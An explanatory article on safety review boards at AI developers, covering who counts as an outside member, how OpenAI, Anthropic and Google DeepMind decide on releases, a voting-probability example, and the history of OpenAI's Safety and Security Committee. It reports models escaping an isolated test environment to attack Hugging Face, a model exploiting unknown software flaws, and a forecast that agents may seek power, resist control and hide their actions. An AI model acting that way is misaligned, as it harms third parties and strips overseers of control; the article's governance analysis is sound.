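# Safety review boards with an outside majority at AI developers

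## What a safety review board is and who sits on it

A safety review board is a standing group that judges whether an AI developer may train a model further, use it inside the company or release it to the public. The harms at issue are severe, and the usual examples are biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, in a single incident.

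From here on, "review board" means a body that reviews particular models or projects at one developer. It may give advice, which the company can ignore, or hold a binding vote, which the company is legally required to follow. Much of the argument about such boards is over who should sit on them. An outside member does not work for the developer and has no other significant business with it, though the developer may pay that person for serving. A board has an outside majority if outside members hold more than half of the voting seats.

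A great deal can go wrong before a model is publicly released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the trouble began in May, when models still in training found a way onto the internet. A board that voted only on releases would have had no say over these events.

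### Five bodies that resemble a review board

Companies and journalists use "independent oversight" to describe several quite different arrangements, so readers can easily assume that one has the powers of another.

The board of directors has legal authority over the whole company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's directors used that power to fire Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A review board can at most stop a model and has no such power over executives. An outside director (one who is not a manager or employee of the company) also does not automatically qualify as an outside member of a review board, because the director may run a firm that does a lot of business with the company.

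Boards often assign one subject to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and can halt a release, is one such committee. It closely resembles a review board because it looks at particular models, but it differs in that it oversees a decision made by management and all its members are directors. Whether OpenAI has a review board with an outside majority depends on whether the SSC is counted as one.

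An advisory council has a looser role than a review board. Its members come from universities, charities or other firms and give their views on a company's general direction. Google announced one for AI in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later. A review board can also be advisory, but it has to reach a judgement on the specific model put before it.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) whose trustees can appoint four of the company's seven directors. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it pursues a stated purpose instead of benefiting named people, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. With one exception described below, the trustees do not vote on whether to release a model.

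Finally, a hired auditor is an outside organisation that examines a model or a process and reports on it. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced in November 2026, four such organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Auditors may be more independent than anyone on a review board, and they may see more. They can embarrass a company by publishing their findings but, unlike board members, they do not vote.

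### Who counts as an outsider

A person's independence depends on whether they work for the developer, whether they own part of it, whether they do other business with it, and who appointed them. Employment and other business determine whether the person counts as an outside member. Equity and appointment don't change that status, but they affect how independent an outside member is.

Suppose a developer asks Ingrid Solheim, a fictional microbiologist who teaches at a public university, to join its review board for a fixed yearly fee. She has never worked for the company, so she passes the employment test. She is also equity-free, meaning she holds no shares, options or other claim on the company's profits or value. But her laboratory gets $400,000 worth of computing from the developer each year under a research agreement, and her graduate students depend on it, so she fails the test for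 other business ties. The chief executive picked her personally and will decide next year whether to renew her term, so she also does badly on the appointment test.

Suppose the board has seven seats, three held by employees and four by people from elsewhere, including Solheim. The company announces an outside majority of four to three. Under the definition used here, the board has only three outside members, because Solheim's research agreement disqualifies her. If the agreement lapsed, she would count as an outside member and the board would have an outside majority, but she would still owe her seat to the executive whose releases she judges.

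The word "significant" in the definition is hard to apply. Paying for a monthly chatbot subscription does not compromise someone, but heading a company with a large contract might. A current example comes from OpenAI's board of directors, which is not a review board. Not For Private Gain points out that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The coalition argues only that this may create conflicts of interest, which seems about right on the evidence. It also matters who applies the test. At OpenAI, the commercial company's board has the authority to decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence.

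Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a stricter standard for the outside organisations that comment on its risk reports. The organisation, its individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting line may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at Anthropic. The organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The LTBT has to approve the choice, so management cannot pick its reviewers alone. These rules apply to commentators without a vote. They would be easy to extend to members of a review board, except that too few people might meet them.

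### One model on its way to release

Developers differ in the details, but the route a model takes through a company is similar enough to describe in general terms.

The process starts with an evaluation team of employees who test the model during training and again when it is a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes two kinds of test. Automated tests run on every model the policy covers and have pass marks that the company sets in advance. Slower tests involve human experts, for instance to see how much the model helps with work in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or prompting may later reveal more. The team then writes up its findings.

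Every later step depends on this write-up, and management controls the team that produces it. It can be hard to tell from outside how secure such a team's position is. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, and the company's reply that the team still exists.

The write-up goes to an internal safety group, usually senior staff from several departments. They judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and, if so, whether the planned safeguards are good enough. They can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose a narrower release, such as access only for vetted customers. An executive, normally the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated, then makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards. The directors, or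 a committee of them, then hear about the decision and may have the power to reverse it.

A review board could replace the internal safety group or sit between that group and the executive. This choice matters less than whether the board's vote is binding. If the board only advises, the chief executive is legally as free to act as before, even when outsiders hold six of its seven seats. With a binding vote, four outside seats are enough to take the decision away from management.

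Under its policy, Anthropic sends a risk report to the outside commentators within a week of giving it to the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the commentators to respond within 30 days. By then the chief executive may already have approved the report. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment and wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the directors and trustees do theirs.

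### Who decides at five developers

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an outside majority on the body that reviews its models internally, or gives any outsider a vote at that stage. The same is probably true of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the evidence is thinner. There is too little evidence to say whether it is true of Meta, the owner of Facebook, or xAI, the maker of the Grok models.

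| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Outsiders with a vote: review / decision / directors' stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Chief executive or a delegate | 0 / 0 / the SSC's part-time directors, who can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff experts; outsiders may comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 0 / 0 / outside directors and LTBT trustees, in one case only |
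| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Launch Review forum | Unknown / unknown / unknown |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The OpenAI entry relies on the company's own description. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a team of "internal safety leaders", and under the framework itself the company's leadership appoints them. The group can ask outside experts for an opinion, which forms one part of the evidence. The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack, promised a revision, but the changes it described concern monitoring, security and training methods, not who decides.

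At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (an employee in charge of carrying out the policy) then make the final decision on the report and on any plans for training or release that follow from it. The directors and the LTBT normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, both must approve the report when a major role in a decision to go ahead is played by what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. This requirement gives people who are not employees a vote in what could become the most contested kind of case.

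But the vote is held under a company policy that the directors can change after consulting the LTBT. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board of directors on such questions. Stokel-Walker also found the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing unclear on who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. The policy does specify who decides, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July 2026.

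According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the same body appears to review models and decide on their release. The forum's membership is not stated. Google also has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, its parent company. Some of those directors may well be outsiders, but the description does not give their number or indicate that the council votes on individual models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the laboratory's April 2026 safety rules, finds their new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement. This suggests, but does not prove, that the forum's members are insiders.

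Meta is unusual in having a board of outsiders whose decisions bind it. However, the Oversight Board rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, not on whether a model is safe to release.

### What people disagree about

An outside majority on the internal review body would be new for OpenAI and Anthropic. People disagree about whether it would change any decisions. Outsiders who read only what the staff have prepared may vote as the staff would have. Supporters of outside seats reply that the concern is the rare case where employees can see the danger but are under pressure from a launch date, a boss and perhaps the valuable shares they hold.

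People also doubt that a company can limit its own power over the board. It can promise removal for cause, which allows dismissal only on listed grounds such as misconduct or incapacity. It can also add vote protection, a rule that no member loses a seat over the substance of a decision. But the company could still decline to renew a troublesome member after a one-year term, or close the board.

A board member with no equity in the company gains nothing when a release raises the share price, but still has something to lose if the company pays them a generous fee. Unpaid service would remove that worry, but it would also exclude most of the people who cannot afford to spend weeks each year reading test results.

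## The case for giving outsiders most of the seats

Employees who sit on a review board usually have more to lose from a blocked release than outsiders do. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have colleagues who have spent a year on it, a manager who has promised it to customers by spring, and company shares that will probably fall if the launch slips. If she votes to block the release, she could lose money and a promotion. An outside member who votes the same way risks at most a fee. Supporters of an outside majority need only believe that even honest people judge a danger less well when their income depends on dismissing it.

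Some employees have made this point about their own employers. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Competition adds to these incentives. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Google, which announced after its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, although the technology had not become safer.

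There is also evidence that many insiders are worried and that staff do not always want to ship. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters on AI governance. In one of them, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help "buy time to address emerging risks". But they asked for something that would slow every company at once. It is much harder to ask an employee on a review board to vote for a delay that holds back only their own employer while its rivals carry on.

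### Employees who object

Schuett and colleagues describe a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. But The Hill reported that signers of the 2024 letter wrote that they "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws concern illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. One of their requests, reported in Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, was for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

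A review board could offer part of this. Schuett and colleagues propose that the engineer go to the board, which can take the matter to the company's directors and advise the engineer on legal help. Because the board is part of the company or has a contract with it, the engineer can share sensitive technical details with less risk of a leak. This works only if employees know about the board and trust it, and at least one member has experience with such cases. Schuett and colleagues find the idea very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

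The board has to vote to open an inquiry, order another test or delay the release, so one sympathetic outsider could hear the engineer's complaint but couldn't act on it alone. If employees hold most of the seats, most of the people voting answer to the same chief executive as the research lead. An outside majority also helps an employee on the board who has doubts, because she can vote with the four outsiders instead of dissenting alone. All of this assumes that the company can't remove the outsiders at will.

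### Promises that someone else can enforce

Developers promise to stop if their tests show too much danger. By the time the results come in, the company has spent heavily on training, a competitor may be about to launch, and the executives who made the promise also decide whether it applies. Regulators and customers can foresee this, and so can rival companies that might slow down if they believed the others would. The company can also rewrite its voluntary rules, as Anthropic has repeatedly done. The promise is more credible if the company needs the consent of outsiders to go ahead.

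Suzanne Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, drew on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Her title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The image suits a company's promise to accept oversight, because Odysseus also ordered the crew to ignore him if he begged to be untied. A company that keeps the power to overrule its review board can still release itself from that promise.

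Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of Nossel's colleagues on the Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that some of an oversight body's decisions should bind the company, and that the company should respond publicly to the rest of its recommendations. They say the company should not be able to take back the body's funding or punish members for decisions it dislikes. The body should control its own membership, publish its reasoning, and apply standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient. They also cite Nossel's earlier argument that Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, a statement of principles for the model, has no enforcement mechanism.

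The Oversight Board as a whole addressed the subject in an open letter to AI companies on October 1, 2026. According to Sina Finance's summary (2026), the letter said that oversight bodies must be independent of the companies they oversee, have a diverse membership and not work in isolation. The title of the Oversight Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) indicates that its members see the design as the hard part.

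Yoshino and Lemos serve on the Oversight Board, which gives them experience few others in the debate have, but readers should also expect some enthusiasm for the kind of body they recommend. They call the board a work in progress and accept that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but they think the main problem in both cases is how to constrain a private company with great power over the public. The comparison seems right about the need for binding decisions. It is less clearly right about the choice of members, because someone can judge a deleted post without knowing how Facebook's software works, whereas judging a dangerous model may require a good deal of technical knowledge.

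Enforcement is also the weak point of the industry's own plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a body they will fund to coordinate testing before release. They say they modeled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new authority has no equivalent overseer. A review board at a single developer has no such agency overseeing it either. Its outside members would have to provide the check themselves, which is one reason their number of votes matters.

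### Inside or outside the company

Schuett and colleagues compare two ways of building what they call an ethics board. An external board is a separate legal entity under contract to the company. It can bind the company legally, is less exposed to the company's internal incentives, and makes the company's commitments more believable. It could also serve several companies and build expertise by doing so. An internal board consists of employees, who get information more easily and understand the company's habits, but senior managers can dismiss them or close the board at any time. Employees also find it harder to speak openly about a risk when addressing it would reduce profits.

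A review board with four outsiders and three employees falls between these two types, and its supporters hope it will combine the independence of the first with the knowledge of the second. Schuett and colleagues do not prescribe such a mixture or say what share of seats outsiders should have. They expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would reduce the companies' power. Yoshino and Lemos do not specify a share either, although a body as independent as the one they describe would presumably include no employees.

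Supporters of outside seats can cite a precedent a level above a safety review board. Yoshino and Lemos note that directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust now hold a majority on Anthropic's board of directors. But those directors do not normally vote on each model.

The arguments so far support having independent members, and a company could satisfy them by adding one or two outsiders to a board of employees. Critics usually complain that these outsiders lend the company their reputations and get little power in return. Suppose two of the seven members are outsiders who vote to block a model, while all five employees vote to approve it. The company releases the model and can truthfully tell a regulator that independent experts sat on the board that reviewed it. If the members have signed confidentiality agreements, the public may never learn that both outsiders objected. The outsiders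 can resign in protest, but each can do so only once.

Even in a minority, two respected outsiders can ask awkward questions and sometimes change their colleagues' minds, and some executives would hesitate to overrule them. But their influence depends on the employees' willingness to listen, which is likely to be lowest when the company most wants to release a model. An outside majority can also use an ordinary vote to call a meeting, order more tests or publish the board's reasons.

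### How much difference the seats make

A simple example with hypothetical numbers gives an idea of the size of the effect. A review board has seven members, and a release goes ahead unless four of them vote to block it. The model is dangerous, so blocking is the right decision. Members vote independently, and each outsider votes to block with probability 0.7 and each insider with probability 0.2.

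A board with four outsiders and three insiders has a 47% chance of reaching four votes to block. All four outsiders vote to block 24% of the time (0.7 multiplied by itself four times). Exactly three of them do so 41% of the time, and at least one insider joins them in 49% of those cases, which adds 20 percentage points. Two outsiders with two or three insiders add almost 3 points, and one outsider with all three insiders adds less than a tenth of a point.

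The table gives the chance that other boards would block a release. The last two columns assume a stricter rule that requires five votes in favour of a release, so three votes against are enough to stop it.

| Outside members, of seven | Four votes block; insiders vote to block at 0.2 | Four votes block; insiders never do | Three votes block; insiders vote to block at 0.2 | Three votes block; insiders never do |
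|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| 3 | 29% | 0% | 64% | 34% |
| 4 | 47% | 24% | 79% | 65% |
| 5 | 64% | 53% | 89% | 84% |

Under the ordinary rule, going from two outsiders to four triples the chance that the board blocks the dangerous model, but a board with an outside majority still approves it more than half the time. Each extra outsider raises the chance of a block by 14 to 18 percentage points, whether or not that person creates a majority.

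The fourth outside seat matters much more if the employees vote as a group. If they never vote to block, three outsiders can never stop a release. Four can, but only when they are unanimous, which happens 24% of the time. A fifth outsider raises the chance of a block to 53%, because the board can then stop a release even if one outsider dissents. A bare majority of outsiders is therefore fragile when the employees vote together, since management needs to win over only one of the four.

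Changing the voting rule can affect how often a board blocks a release as much as changing its members. Three outsiders under the stricter rule block the dangerous model 64% of the time, the same as five outsiders under the ordinary one. Even if the insiders always approve, four outsiders block 65% of the time when a release needs five votes. Depending on the voting rule, a company could announce an outside majority that has little power or give real power to an outside minority. Anyone judging a proposed board should therefore ask how many votes a release needs and what happens if the board fails to reach a decision, because absences and abstentions help management if the release then goes ahead.

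The stricter rule also blocks more safe models. Suppose a model is safe, and each outsider wrongly votes to block it with probability 0.2 and each insider with probability 0.05. A board with four outsiders then blocks the model 0.6% of the time under the ordinary rule and 5% of the time under the stricter one. If 5 of every 100 models the board reviews are dangerous, the ordinary rule stops an average of 2.3 dangerous models and 0.6 safe ones, while the stricter rule stops 3.9 dangerous models and 5.0 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore stops 1.6 more dangerous models and 4.3 more safe ones. It is worth having if releasing a dangerous model does at least three times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. That is easy to believe for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but harder to believe for a model with modest risks whose delay would let a less careful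 rival take the market.

The example's least realistic assumption is that members vote independently, since all seven read the same write-up from the same evaluation team. In the extreme case, the four outsiders always vote together, blocking a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.2. Under the ordinary rule, the chance of a correct block then rises from 47% to 70%, and the chance of a mistaken block rises from 0.6% to 20%. Out of 100 models, the board would stop 3.5 of the 5 dangerous ones and 19 of the 95 safe ones. Mistaken blocks become more common because four people who always agree give the board only one opinion, while members who judge separately can outvote a colleague who has made a mistake. Real boards presumably fall somewhere in between.

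### Outsiders know less

One objection is that outsiders understand the models less well than the people who built them. Schuett and colleagues accept that external boards take longer to get the information they need and to learn how a company works. Most outside members would also have other jobs. If poor information lowered the outsiders' probability of voting to block a dangerous model from 0.7 to 0.45, a board with four of them would block it only 18% of the time under the ordinary rule. A board with two well-informed outsiders would block it 15% of the time, so a company that gives outsiders four seats but little information gives up almost no extra control.

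This objection is strong against a board of only outsiders, but weaker against a mixed one. In the example, three members are employees, who can explain the test results to the others and point out misunderstandings. Some relevant knowledge is also scarce inside a developer. A microbiologist like the fictional Ingrid Solheim may well know more than the staff about what a beginner can and cannot do in a laboratory. The board also need not rely only on its own expertise. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could commission an outside audit or hire a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses.

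After the evaluation team estimates how likely a model is to help an attacker, someone has to decide whether that likelihood is acceptable. That judgment isn't technical, and engineers have no special authority to make it. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. She replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The outside members of a review board would be unelected too, but at least they wouldn't be deciding how much risk is acceptable for a product they profit from.

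Schuett and colleagues worry that a company's own teams may check their work less carefully if they count on the board to catch mistakes, and that a part-time board might manage only a superficial review. The company would then have two weak checks instead of one good one. Schuett and colleagues think clear expectations and suitable incentives would reduce the problem. In practice, staff would probably have to finish and sign their own assessment before the board sees it.

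### Outsiders who all know each other

Outsiders may still come from a single circle. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the connections among AI companies, the organisations that evaluate their models, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities help start evaluation organisations, and that staff move freely among all three. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI chose both organisations for its embedded assessments.

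Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money had set up the inspectors. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable person with no connection to the organisation would trust an assessment less after reading the full details of the conflicts. He is writing about evaluation organisations, not members of review boards, and his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can trust it. He does not try to show that any particular assessment was biased. His complaint also applies to review boards, because a developer looking for four outsiders who understand catastrophic AI risk would probably start with these organisations.

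If it hired all four there, they would probably make the same mistakes, and the voting example suggests how harmful that could be. It is hard to say which way they would err. People who have spent years studying catastrophic risk might see it where it isn't, and people whose friends work at the developer might trust its staff too readily.

The evaluators have partly accepted the point in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the network that Bak-Coleman criticises. The letter asks developers to use several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them say publicly where they disagree. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Applied to a review board, these rules would exclude people with the most direct conflicts,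 but they would do little to prevent a board from having four members who trained together and get their grants from the same funder.

Yoshino and Lemos want members from different regions and cultures, mainly because AI crosses borders and a body with members from one country would lack legitimacy elsewhere. That is a good reason, but differences in profession and funding probably matter more than nationality for catching mistakes. A biologist from Brazil and one from Norway may interpret a laboratory test in much the same way. Yoshino and Lemos also propose that the body control its own membership. This would keep the company from packing it, but could make it less diverse, because members who choose their own successors tend to choose people they know.

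A developer could avoid this by letting different institutions nominate candidates, such as a national academy of sciences for one seat and a public health agency for another. There are enough people to choose from. Pielemeier compared the four open letters and found that relatively few names appeared on more than one. He regards this as a sign of poor coordination in the field, but it also means there are more candidates for a review board. The 84 signatories of one letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, are academics, technical experts and civil society groups, mostly based outside the rich countries where the large developers operate. Many of them would need help interpreting a model's test results, which the three employees on the board could provide.

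## The case for management deciding, with outside directors able to stop it

OpenAI and Anthropic let their executives decide whether to release a model, and rely on directors to step in if the executives get it wrong. Someone who accepts that executives are under commercial pressure can still favour this arrangement if they think that a part-time board of outsiders would decide more slowly and with less understanding, and that directors who can stop a release are sufficient protection.

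The employees who test a model are the first to see what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of evaluations, staff concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that they could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, which the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by the next day the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. An outside board might not have been able to meet by then.

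Some decisions have to be made even faster. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its training runs. The most serious alerts now go straight to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The need to act quickly is a good reason to let management stop a model without asking anyone, but a weaker reason to let it release one, because a launch is rarely urgent. A company could allow any senior executive to halt a model and still require the outsiders' consent to release it. Delay can do harm if attackers already have a comparable tool and defenders are waiting for theirs, but a board could take that into account when it votes.

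Secrecy also matters, but it is mainly a reason to keep a board small, whoever sits on it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model discovered two unknown software flaws during a test and used them in an attack. The company was still reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers when it published the result. Each additional person who reads such a test report could leak it, but the directors who oversee the decision may need to read it even if management makes the decision.

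Supporters also want one person to be responsible. If a release goes badly after a four-to-three vote, each member can blame the other six. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for accepting any remaining risk. That should make an executive more careful about ordinary failures. But being able to blame someone afterwards is less reassuring for the harms the framework covers, which start at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

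The best argument is probably that outside directors already have the legal authority a new review board would lack. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, as Stokel-Walker explains, so few executives could ignore an objection from the Foundation's directors. It is less certain that directors would use this authority, given how quickly Altman returned after OpenAI's directors dismissed him in 2023.

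### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to December 2023. Members serve one-year terms, and the company's leadership chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Under the version of April 2025, a model goes through these steps:

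1. Staff send the SAG a report on what the model can do. The group judges whether the model has crossed a "High" or "Critical" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or the ability to speed up AI research. It can ask for deeper tests before deciding.
2. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. They list the ways in which severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the evidence that those safeguards work.
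3. The SAG recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".
4. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand reports and review the decision. The board of directors can reverse it or order a different course.

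Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a decision by failing to reach one. There is also a fast track for emergencies. These rules fit the view that somebody has to be able to act, but they let an executive in a hurry skip the only formal review before the decision, which would leave the directors as the only check.

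At OpenAI, a model is released unless the directors act to stop it, whereas a review board whose consent was required would have to meet and vote before each release. This difference matters because part-time directors who have to find the dangerous model among many launches are more likely to miss it than members who must approve each one, and OpenAI says it now releases better models more often than before.

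Management also has a large say over the standard it has to meet. Changes to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a delegate decides. One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. These conditions are sensible, but management makes the judgement about risk unless the directors intervene.

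### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

It is unclear whether an outside director could halt a launch that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum had approved. The Alphabet directors on the AGI Futures Council might be able to stop one informally, but that is a guess.

At Anthropic, the directors and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of a decision only after executives have made it, so the trustees influence the company mainly by choosing people. The trustees appoint four directors and can remove them. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and control the appointment of the other three directors.

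If Anthropic were three weeks from releasing a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees might have to replace directors and then wait for the new majority to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's SSC could act on the model directly. The trustees' power is better suited to dealing with a chief executive who ignores danger year after year, although the OpenAI Foundation has a similar power over its company's directors. Much also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that selecting five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees.

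### The Safety and Security Committee since 2024

OpenAI's board created the SSC on May 28, 2024. Less than ten days earlier, according to Fortune (2024), the company had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) named four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. In August, while Altman was still a member, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University,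 was joining too.

The review led the company to remake the committee in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new body as an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, the five other employees and Taylor no longer had seats. Together with the full board, the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The company's leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models.

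The next change came from a review by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were examining OpenAI's plan to restructure its commercial arm so that it could raise money more easily. In October 2025 the company signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Stokel-Walker reports that the memorandum lets the SSC require changes to safety procedures and even halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.

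That last power matters because management writes the thresholds, which cover only three kinds of danger. The SSC's remit is much wider. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee was concerned with the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, including the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. The committee could therefore have good reason to object to a model that passed every test in the Preparedness Framework.

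Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and the 2024 announcement had given it a power to delay. OpenAI had granted that power on its own, in a blog post, but has now agreed with a state official that the committee will keep it. The memorandum also gives Kolter "full observation rights" at meetings of the commercial company's board, where he has no vote, and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions.

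Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire its own staff. Staff matter because without them, the members have to rely on briefings from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to question, and they may not know which test results to ask for.

### The current members

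Paul Christiano joined the SSC in September 2026. If all the 2024 members remain, the committee now has five people. When O'Brien described the committee in November 2025, everyone except Kolter also sat on the commercial board.

| Member | Joined | Other roles, past and present | Place on the commercial board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | Head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department | Observer |
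| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general, former commander of US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Government adviser on AI, founder of the Alignment Research Center | Observer |

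None of the five is an OpenAI employee. The SSC would have an outside majority if it counted as a review board, even if dealings between Quora and OpenAI meant that D'Angelo failed the test for other business ties.

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a director of the Foundation but only a non-voting observer on the commercial board. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. There he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise in the area he knows best.

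Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day OpenAI announced his appointment. He wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then rise very quickly. Developers train their AI agents to maximize reward, and he thinks this could lead the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that the numbers only express his rough beliefs. Together they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the two later years.

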